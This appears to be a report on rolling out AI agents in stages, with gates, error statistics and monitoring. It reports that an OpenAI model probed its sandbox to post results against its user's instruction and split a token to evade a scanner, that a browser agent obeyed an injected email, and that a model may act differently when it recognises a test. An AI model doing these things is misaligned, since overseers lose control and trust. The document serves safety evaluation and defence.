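In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, because the agency could train this smaller group. The agents could use their built-in abilities but couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. They could also work only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data.

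During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and tried out a way for developers to connect to approved outside tools from a sandbox. It had testers attack these safeguards before it relied on them.

The second phase was beginning in May 2026. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to vendors and contractors. It would introduce connections to outside tools separately, first to its own developers and then gradually to the rest of the government. The first would be the design tool Figma, and others, such as the code platform GitLab, would follow according to demand and risk. This is a sensible way to separate adding users from adding tools without halting either, since experienced users try the new tools while new users learn the basic agent.

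The first phase revealed mostly practical problems. Some network settings didn't work, people received too many requests for approval, and the route to outside tools was so hard to set up that GovTech simplified it. These problems depend on the people and computers involved, so testing the agent by itself would probably have missed them. GovTech's account includes no figures for errors or incidents, so it is hard to judge how much harm the phases prevented.

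### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic has published more numbers about Claude for Chrome, an agent that reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in a user's browser. Its main danger is prompt injection through web pages and emails. In one early test, an email claimed that security rules required the user to delete messages, and the agent deleted them without asking.

The pilot began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that the company blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and that the agent asked before taking risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic wanted testers whose work wasn't sensitive. It reasonably argued that it needed real users because internal tests can't reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make or the attacks they face. The programmer Willison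 (2025) noted that most of the announcement and its support page dealt with security risks.

Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on the Max plan in November 2025 and to users on the other paid plans in December, while the agent was still in beta. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the general release in 2026. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's tests at each step.

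| Step | Users | Test | Without the newest safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each setting | Opus 4.5: 7.6% | Opus 4.5: 1.4% |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 5: 3.8% (no added safeguards) | Opus 5: 0%; Fable 5: 0.3% |

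Between the last two steps, Anthropic reported on a help page that Opus 4.8 had a rate below 0.08 percent in an internal test that combined known techniques.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a steady fall from 11.2 percent to almost nothing. Opus 4.5 is the best check, because Anthropic tried it on both the November test and the later, harder one. With the strongest safeguards from November, the attack success rate was 1.4 percent on the first and 16.7 percent on the second. The tests also differed in other ways, so the harder attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company relying on the 1.4 percent figure would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do. Anthropic warned in November that even a 1 percent success rate was a "meaningful risk".

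Results within the newest test are good evidence of real improvement. Without added safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent of the time against Opus 5. Anthropic has retired its original test, on which no attack succeeded against its newest models, because it can no longer distinguish a good defence from a better one. In August 2025, Anthropic's new safeguards also cut the success rate of the pilot's browser-specific attacks from 35.7 percent to zero, but that set contained only four types of attack.

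All these rates come from deliberate attacks in Anthropic's own tests. They don't measure how often the pilot's users encountered an attack or lost anything. Anthropic says it now uses attacks found through real-world monitoring in its training, but outsiders can't tell how much the limited pilot contributed and how much came from better models and harder tests.

The general release mainly widened the agent's autonomy, since all paying subscribers already had access. The agent can now act without asking each time, because it uses the same kind of automatic reviewer as Claude Code's auto mode. Users can turn this off. If harmful actions became more common after the release, fewer approvals would be an obvious possible cause, though a newer model could also explain the increase.

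### How agents differ from ordinary software

Canary releases work well for Cloudflare and CrowdStrike because a bad change usually causes crashes or error pages within minutes. But a bank confirms a payment to the wrong account in the same way as a correct one. In the earlier example, the supplier took ten working days to complain, so the wholesaler would learn very little from a two-day canary release. It needs to wait longer than the errors take to appear, or find a faster way to detect them, such as asking suppliers to confirm receipt.

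Rare cases are also harder to catch when the agent handles few invoices. At ten invoices a day, a fault that affects one in 10,000 would appear about once every 1,000 working days, or four years, instead of every 25 days. Programmers can often find rare faults in ordinary software by reading the code, but nobody can read a language model in the same way. The wholesaler should therefore plant rare cases in the replay and the sandbox instead of waiting for them to appear.

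The wholesaler doesn't control every change. A model update from the provider may change all of the agent's decisions at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty rules reached all its customers at once. If the provider offers a fixed version, the wholesaler can keep using it while testing the new one in a replay and a shadow run, then give the new version a small share of the invoices. If the provider withdraws the old version too soon, the agent can go back to proposing payments for clerks to release.

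IMDA includes model updates among the changes that should trigger a review. It suggests that a change of model may require a full review, while minor changes such as refined instructions may follow a lighter process. That would save work, but the outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both came from changes to settings, which went through a lighter process than software did. An agent's standing instructions are similar to those settings because changing one sentence can affect every payment. Once the wholesaler has built a replay, running it after each edit takes little work, and the wholesaler could try even a small edit on a tenth of the invoices first.

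### A schedule for the payments agent

The table shows an invented schedule for the wholesaler. It has no dates because each step lasts until the wholesaler has enough evidence to take the next one.

| Step | What the agent does | Most it could pay wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Processes 2,000 old invoices once and every known forgery ten times | Nothing |
| Sandbox | Uses copied records and a simulated bank | Nothing, if the sandbox is sealed |
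| Report only | Reads live invoices and lists mismatches | Nothing directly |
| Preview | Proposes 40 payments a day, which a clerk checks and makes by hand | Nothing directly |
| Shadow run | Processes all 400 daily invoices alongside the clerks | Nothing |
| Canary release | Releases ten payments a day of up to $1,000 each, to long-standing suppliers | $10,000 a day |
| More invoices | Releases up to 100 payments a day to the same suppliers, with the same limit | $25,000 in half an hour |
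| Larger amounts | Releases payments of up to $5,000 to the same suppliers | $125,000 in half an hour |
| More suppliers | Handles the 380 daily invoices of up to $5,000 from all suppliers | $125,000 in half an hour |
| Bank details | Requests changes for ten small suppliers, which a person confirms by phone | $15,000 a day to changed accounts |

The canary release is small enough to be safe even if the wholesaler is slow to notice a fault. If every payment went to the wrong place for ten working days, the loss would be:

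10 × $1,000 × 10 = $100,000

That is within the $150,000 the wholesaler can bear. At 100 payments a day, the same fault would cost $1 million in ten days. The wholesaler would then have to detect the fault and stop the agent within half an hour, so it should practise both during the canary release. Without telling the clerks, a manager could have the payment tool send a few payments to a test account the wholesaler owns, and time how long the clerks take to notice and press the stop button.

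Until the last step, clerks handle all changes of bank details, and the payment tool blocks the agent from editing those records. The wholesaler gets its best early evidence of how the agent handles forgeries from the replay and the sandbox, where it can try hundreds of them without risking money. It should add new forgeries regularly, because an agent that rejects all the old ones may still accept a new one.

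## Deciding when to widen or withdraw an agent's authority

The wholesaler's schedule has no dates, so someone must decide when there is enough evidence to move the agent to the next stage, and when to move it back. If the team that runs the agent decides without set criteria, it will probably promote the agent after a few good weeks, since nothing has gone wrong and the next stage saves more work. A promotion gate prevents this because the company writes down in advance what evidence is required and who must approve the move.

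### A written authorization for one agent

The World Economic Forum proposes recording these decisions in a single document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so a company using the same software to pay suppliers and to check expense claims would need two profiles. The table lists the profile's seven sections, with invented entries for the wholesaler.

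| Section | What it records | Entry for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, boundaries and owner | Matches and pays invoices, has no role in payroll, and belongs to the accounts manager |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | The invoice mailbox, orders, supplier records and payment tool |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do, may do on conditions and may never do | The operating envelope and the register of actions |
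| D. Controls and enforcement | How software enforces each limit | The payment tool rejects accounts that nobody has confirmed |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The evidence required for release and for each later expansion | A threshold for each step of the schedule |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What has happened and what has changed since release | Blocked payments, suppliers' complaints and new model versions |
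| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved the agent, and when they must decide again | The accounts manager and finance director, every three months |

A company fills in the profile over three phases, each with its own gate. In the design phase, it completes the first three sections and plans the controls and tests. The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and the risk owner, who accepts the risk, must both approve the profile for it to pass the gate. At the wholesaler, the finance director would be a more sensible risk owner than the accounts manager, who has more to gain from the agent's success.

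In the second phase, the company builds the controls, runs the tests and practises pausing the agent. The agent goes live only if it meets the thresholds from the design phase, monitoring is working, and the required people have signed. In the third phase, the company operates the agent and requires new evidence and signatures for every expansion. The owners also reconsider the agent's authority on a fixed schedule, and sooner after an incident, a new tool, or a change in the agent's behaviour, scope or surroundings.

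Because the company sets the thresholds before it runs the tests, nobody can decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. The Forum also wants each result tied to the exact version of the agent that produced it, and evidence that the agent is worth having, such as a comparison with human performance. An agent that makes no mistakes but saves no time could therefore fail the gate.

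The Forum calls the profile an early contribution towards a standard. The profile gives no numerical thresholds, so the wholesaler has to work out for itself how many clean invoices to require.

### How much a clean record can show

Suppose that the agent fails on a fraction *p* of invoices, and that each invoice is independent of the others. The chance of processing *n* invoices without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

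(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run that long with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a report of no complications. The rule works for samples larger than about 30.

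Ten clean days of the shadow run cover 4,000 invoices, so the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ 4,000, or 0.075 percent. The wholesaler handles 100,000 invoices in a year of 250 working days, so 75 a year would go wrong at that rate. The agent's actual error rate may be much lower, but ten clean days aren't enough evidence to establish that.

The canary release provides even less evidence about error rates. At ten payments a day, ten clean days cover 100 payments, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 3 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take 300 clean working days at the same pace. So the wholesaler should estimate error rates mainly from the shadow run, and use the canary release to learn whether real payments arrive and how quickly people notice when they don't.

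For severe failures, the numbers become hopeless. Say the wholesaler would accept the $400,000 diversion from the earlier example at most once in ten years, which is once in a million invoices. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million clean invoices:

3,000,000 ÷ (400 × 250) = 30 years

To show that a failure happens less than once in a given period, any business needs a record about three times that long with no such failure.

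A software provider with 1,000 customers like the wholesaler could collect 3 million invoices in eight working days. Those invoices would provide good evidence about faults in reading invoices, but weaker evidence about any one customer, because its supplier records, its credentials and the forgers who target it may differ from those of other customers.

### Mistakes in using the rule

A lack of recorded failures counts in an agent's favor only if someone would have noticed a failure, so the wholesaler shouldn't count a live payment as a success until the supplier has confirmed it.

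Repeating a test until the agent passes also makes the result unreliable. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 invoices has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. If the team reruns the test after each failure, up to ten attempts in total, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 40 percent. The team should find and fix the cause of a failure before starting a new count.

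A strict gate will sometimes hold back a good agent too. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 invoices still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The wholesaler could instead allow at most one error across 4,750 invoices, which supports the same upper bound of 0.1 percent. The good agent would then pass 92 percent of the time instead of 74 percent, but processing the extra invoices would take about four more days.

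Treating the upper bound as the likely failure rate is also a mistake. If two copies of the same agent have clean records of 300 and 3,000 invoices, their upper bounds are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. A manager who used these figures to forecast losses would expect the first copy to cost ten times as much, when the only difference is how long each has been running. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire in later calculations, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends starting from everything already known about the event, which for the wholesaler would include the results of the replay. People may reasonably disagree about how much a replay shows, so the company should record its assumptions.

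### Why similar cases count for less

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but many invoices are alike. If the agent can read one invoice in a supplier's usual layout, it can probably read the next 39. Survey statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If the 4,000 invoices come in 100 layouts with 40 invoices each, and the correlation is 0.1 (an invented value), the effective sample is:

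4,000 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 816

The upper bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.37 percent. If every invoice in a layout had the same result, the 4,000 invoices would count as only 100, and the upper bound would be 3 percent. This correction is rough, especially for rare events, and a clean record has no failures from which to estimate the correlation. The wholesaler could check whether harmless errors, such as misread dates, tend to occur in the same layouts. It could also choose test invoices from as many layouts as possible, which would help more than adding invoices from its largest suppliers.

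The total may also include few dangerous cases. If only ten of the 4,000 invoices came with a change of bank details, the record tests how the agent handles such changes only ten times. The rule of three is too rough for a sample this small, but if the agent made no errors in those ten cases, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 26 percent on its error rate. Adding forged letters to the replay increases the count, but old forgeries are not a representative sample of new ones.

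### What a gate should require

A rollout can therefore measure failures that happen fairly often, perhaps at least once in 1,000 cases. It can't show that a severe failure is rare enough to ignore, so the wholesaler needs limits that keep the loss bearable however often the agent fails.

These limits also need tests, but far fewer. A fixed rule that rejects a $6,000 payment today will reject it tomorrow unless someone changes the rule or the records it relies on. Testers can check amounts just below and just above the limit, payments split into several parts, and every route a payment can take to the bank.

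An invented gate for raising the payment limit from $1,000 to $5,000 might have these requirements:

- In the shadow run, the agent made at most one wrong payment in 4,750 invoices, drawn from at least 100 layouts and including amounts up to $5,000.
- Suppliers have confirmed every payment in the latest month of live work.
- The payment tool blocked every forbidden request that testers tried.
- In three unannounced exercises, staff noticed a fault and stopped the agent within half an hour.
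- The accounts manager and finance director have signed.

Only the first two requirements concern how well the agent behaves. The fourth matters because the $125,000 exposure estimate assumed that staff could stop the agent within half an hour. If they need two hours to stop it, the agent should stay at the lower limit even if it hasn't made a mistake.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

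In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn about rare failures from smaller samples. A model may respond differently each time it receives the same input, but an ordinary test records only whether one response was bad. They instead estimated the probability that each input would produce a bad response, which they call its elicitation probability. Two forged letters might both fail to fool the payments agent in a single test, although one would succeed once in 100 attempts and the other once in a million.

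The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the number of inputs grows. Jones and colleagues found that its negative logarithm shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of inputs increases tenfold. In an invented example, the most effective of 100 forged letters works 0.1 percent of the time, and the most effective of 1,000 works 1 percent of the time. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase multiplies them by two-thirds. The forecast is then 4.6 percent for the most effective of 10,000 letters and 13 percent for the most effective of 100,000. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest results, not just two.

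In their main experiments, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst result in much larger samples, then checked the forecasts. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for this kind of forecast, the share was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

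A factor of ten matters a lot to an accounts department, because it could be the difference between one diverted payment a year and one a month. But even a rough warning is valuable to a developer who would otherwise see no failures. The more serious limitation is that the small and large samples came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real use differs from the test, and they note that attackers may adapt.

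*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested a method for forecasting a model's worst result on toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, measuring how likely each model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst result for all eleven models. Such errors can occur when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, and reports doing this with little or no loss of safety or performance on the models' main task.

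Another method deliberately makes the failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often. The researchers sample from the unsafe version and weight each response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it, so a response that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful response about 95 percent of the time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes a similar approach and points out that if a billion people run agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure may happen many times.

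Each estimate applies to a particular input, so someone still has to think of the forged letter. Altering a model also requires access to its internals, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. The wholesaler could use a simpler version of the idea by running each forged letter 100 times instead of ten and examining any that succeeded even once.

### Measuring reliability

A success rate also leaves out how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

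- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results.

The measure for consistent results is strict. Each task's score is calculated by doubling the success rate, subtracting one and squaring the result. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, as does an agent that fails all five, because both are consistent. An agent that succeeds in four out of five scores only 0.36. This strictness seems right for the payments agent, which has to reject the same forged letter every time.

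Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers had excluded another 24 customer-service tasks because they contained known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

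Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. Recent models handled tool failures well but were still sensitive to rewording. They had become better at stating their overall confidence, but on the harder general tasks they were not noticeably better at identifying their wrong answers. If a company wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a clerk, the agent may therefore not recognise them. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

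Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score. They calculate safety as one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm 1 percent of the time scores 0.99. At 400 invoices a day, that agent would cause such harm four times a day, and averaging its safety score with the others would make this even harder to see. The researchers recommend treating safety as a separate requirement, and suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before promoting an agent from a pilot. They would require more reliability from an agent that acts alone than from one whose work a person checks.

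Their results are more useful for deciding how to test an agent than for estimating how often one will fail at the wholesaler. They come from only 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 tasks), a language model judged the violations, and the tests excluded deliberate attacks.

### When an agent recognises a test

Relying on test results means assuming that the agent will behave the same way in live work. A model may detect signs that it is in a test, such as a bank called "Test Bank", suppliers with implausible names or an unusually high number of forged letters. If it is more careful when it does, even 3 million clean test invoices would be weak evidence of how it will handle real ones. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because a model's output depends on everything in its input.

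The World Economic Forum tells companies to account for deceptive behaviour during evaluation, and lists deliberately poor performance in tests among the warning signs. It gives no data on how common either is. The wholesaler can at least make its tests harder to distinguish from real work by using real suppliers' names and layouts, and by mixing a few forgeries into the live mailbox while the payment tool holds any resulting payment. It should assign similar forgeries at random to the sandbox and the live mailbox, so that neither set is harder to detect. If the agent then rejects 99 percent of forgeries in the sandbox but only 90 percent in the live mailbox, the sandbox results are too optimistic.

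### Signals that something is going wrong

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't, because a check stopped it or the company was lucky. The Forum wants companies to record and investigate near misses as well as incidents, so they can strengthen controls before a failure repeats. Near misses are much more common than losses, so a company can measure them sooner.

Say the agent asks to pay an unconfirmed account eight times in 4,000 invoices, and the payment tool blocks all eight requests. The rate of attempts is 0.2 percent. If other tests showed that the tool misses one such request in 1,000, the combined rate of wrong payments would be:

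0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002

The combined failure rate is then two in a million, which is too low for any direct test to confirm in a reasonable time. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the tool is no more likely to fail when the agent fails. A forged phone call that puts a false account on the confirmed list would cause both to fail at once, making the true rate much higher.

Some attempts at forbidden actions deserve a stronger response than others. A request to pay an unconfirmed account may come from a misread digit, but if the agent tries to use a credential nobody gave it, the company's whole analysis of what the agent can reach may be wrong. The Forum would also contain an agent immediately if it collected unusual data or credentials, tried to influence what its supervisors see, or kept some behaviour after a reset.

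How often people override the agent is another signal, though an ambiguous one. A sudden rise suggests that the agent has got worse or the work has changed. A fall may mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped reading its requests. The manager can use the planted invoices to help tell which.

### Withdrawing authority

IMDA recommends deciding beforehand how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one should halt the agent until someone has investigated the alert, and a catastrophic malfunction may call for shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. Raising an alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose a clerk audits 100 of the agent's payments each working day and finds one mistake on average. A threshold of five mistakes a day would trigger a false alarm slightly less than once a year,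 while a threshold of four would trigger about five a year. If the true error rate rose to 5 percent, the threshold of five would catch the change on the first day about 56 percent of the time.

The table shows some invented triggers for the wholesaler.

| Trigger | Who or what acts | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| One request to pay an unconfirmed account | Payment tool | Hold the invoice for a clerk |
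| Five or more mistakes in a daily audit of 100 payments | Payment tool | The agent proposes payments, and clerks release them |
| Use of a credential that nobody gave the agent | Monitoring software | Revoke all the agent's credentials |
| A supplier reports a missing payment | Accounts manager | Stop payments to recently changed accounts |
| The order records are wrong or out of date | Any clerk | Stop the agent |
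| The provider announces a new model version | Accounts manager | Keep the old version, or return to the shadow run |

Automatic triggers work even when staff are away, and nobody has to argue for reducing the agent's authority each time. But they catch only the kinds of problems someone anticipated. A clerk may notice that a supplier's emails have changed in tone, or that several small oddities began on the same day, long before any count reaches a threshold. The wholesaler therefore needs both automatic triggers and staff judgment, and it should let software reduce the agent's authority but never restore it. The Forum similarly wants a person to review every change to the agent.

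A business can withdraw some of an agent's authority without switching it off. If the agent has trouble only with large invoices, the wholesaler can lower its payment limit to $1,000 and let it keep handling smaller ones. If the cause is unknown, it is safer to have the agent go back to proposing payments, because clerks then make the decisions and the proposals still provide evidence about the agent's performance.

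All this depends on people who can still do the work. IMDA warns that staff who rely on agents may forget how to perform critical tasks by hand, which leaves a company exposed when an agent fails. A wholesaler that can't pay its suppliers without the agent will be reluctant to stop it. To keep its clerks in practice, the wholesaler could have them process all the invoices themselves one day a month. If it retires the agent, the Forum recommends removing the agent's credentials, closing any remaining automated routes, and assigning the agent's tasks to a person or a successor.

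### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some employees monitored access to the model, which then did things that none of the company's existing tests had revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

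In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. The scanner, which checked actions one at a time, had stopped the first attempt but missed a series of actions that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as tasks went on, so it trained the model to remember them during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Users gained a better view of what the model was doing.

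Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The company then restored access for a limited group. Several weeks later, on July 20, 2026, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access.

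The order of events is a good example for other companies: limited access, a pause, a search for causes, new tests and limited access again. But the replay is limited evidence of how well the safeguards would handle something new, because OpenAI designed them in response to these same incidents. OpenAI also gives no number of cases or catch rate, and notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

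One of the incidents rated low-severity also seems to deserve a higher rating. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. A company that rates near misses by what happened instead of what could have happened will restore authority too early. If the payments agent tried to send $250,000 to a stranger and failed only because the bank's connection dropped, it would deserve as much scrutiny as if the payment had gone through.

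### Which changes cancel earlier evidence

Evidence about an agent can stop applying when the agent or its surroundings change, even without an incident. IMDA's list of triggers for a review includes model updates, modified tools, changes in the business, declining performance and new regulations. IMDA suggests that a company may need to reassess the risk immediately if a change affects high-stakes decisions.

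A change may invalidate only some of the evidence, because tests of the agent's behaviour and tests of the limits depend on different things. The table shows how the wholesaler might treat some common changes.

| Change | What to test again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates, the replay and the response to forgeries | Tests of the payment tool's limits and the stop button |
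| Edited instructions | The replay, then a shadow run if results differ | Tests of the limits and the stop button |
| New tool or wider credential | The register, dangerous combinations, the exposure and the replay | Tests of existing limits, if the new access offers no way round them |
| Higher payment limit | Error rates on larger invoices, and the exposure | Error rates on smaller invoices |
| New bank or payment tool | Every limit, payment references and the stop button | Error rates in matching invoices to orders |
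| Fewer staff on duty | The time people take to notice a fault and stop the agent | Error rates and tests of the limits |

Frequent model updates limit how much evidence any record can provide. If the provider replaces the model every three months, each version handles at most about 25,000 invoices. Even if a version processes all of them without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.012 percent, or about 12 failures a year. The 30-year test for a one-in-a-million failure would have to restart with each new version, 119 times in all.

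The wholesaler can still use what it learned about the old version. It can give both versions the same 4,000 invoices and have a clerk examine only those on which their decisions differ. If there are 30 of these, the clerk can review them all in an afternoon. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, so the wholesaler should also check a random sample of the invoices on which the decisions match.

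## What companies do in practice and what caution costs

Few companies seem to test their agents as thoroughly as the wholesaler's promotion gate would require. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users. Fifteen had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on users' feedback, monitoring, and trying different versions on live users. Most of the 20 teams kept their agents to tasks with a fixed outline.

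### Short tasks and human checks

Besides the interviews, the researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers of the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot. They collected the data between April and November 2025. Every question was optional, and fewer than 86 people answered each one. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68 percent said at most ten and 47 percent said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74 percent had people check the output, 52 percent used a language model as a judge, and 42 percent used fixed rules. Some used more than one method.

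In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had set the order of the main steps in advance. One agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then looks for risks. It chooses its own approach only within each step. Another agent investigates software faults and writes reports, but can't change the live system. Teams often started with their own employees as users, as GovTech did, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were on hand.

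Keeping an agent's runs short limits how much it does on its own, but not what it has permission to do. PocketOS, for example, lost its database to a single command. The payments agent needs only four steps to send money, so it would count as a cautious deployment even if nobody checked its payments until afterwards.

The study can't show whether short tasks helped these agents succeed, because it covers only agents that reached users, and failed projects may have used short tasks too. Pan and colleagues also found many participants through their own professional contacts. They present the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem and warn against using them to estimate how common each practice is.

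Slow feedback was a common problem. The insurance agent's team learns about some mistakes only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is late. The wholesaler has the same problem with a false account number.

### Growing reliance on automatic approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its models, so it doesn't depend, as surveys do, on what people remember and choose to report. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way.

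These figures are reassuring but probably overstate human involvement, because Anthropic had Claude classify the calls and found that it often labeled calls as involving a human when they didn't. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and nearly half of the calls were for software work. The last of the payments agent's four steps sends money, so about a quarter of its actions are hard to reverse. Someone counting single actions would also probably class a change of bank details as reversible.

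Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, where a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

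That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, and that checking such work in finance may take much more effort. A clerk watching the payments agent would see nothing odd about a payment to a false account, and couldn't stop it once the bank had paid.

People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, probably in part because people can't approve hundreds of steps one by one. Software companies are trying to reduce the number of approval requests. Cursor, whose programming tool PocketOS used, reports that its automatic reviewer interrupts only about 7 percent of chats. This figure measures convenience, not how many dangerous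 actions the reviewer misses.

### Project Vend, an agent with a small shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, gave an agent wide freedom in a setting where it could do little damage. They had it run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The first phase lasted from March 13 to April 17, 2025, according to the business magazine Inc.

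The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*. It was to make a profit and avoid ordering far more than the machine could hold, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its email tool couldn't reach the outside world, and its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff also restocked the shelves.

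Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. Anthropic reports that it priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. That mistake costs a few dollars in a shop this size, but it is the same kind of error as a false account number in a supplier's record.

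Customers easily talked Claudius into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, then offered them again within days. An agent's admission of a mistake is therefore poor evidence that it won't repeat the mistake. On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know why this happened.

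Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before answering a request. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

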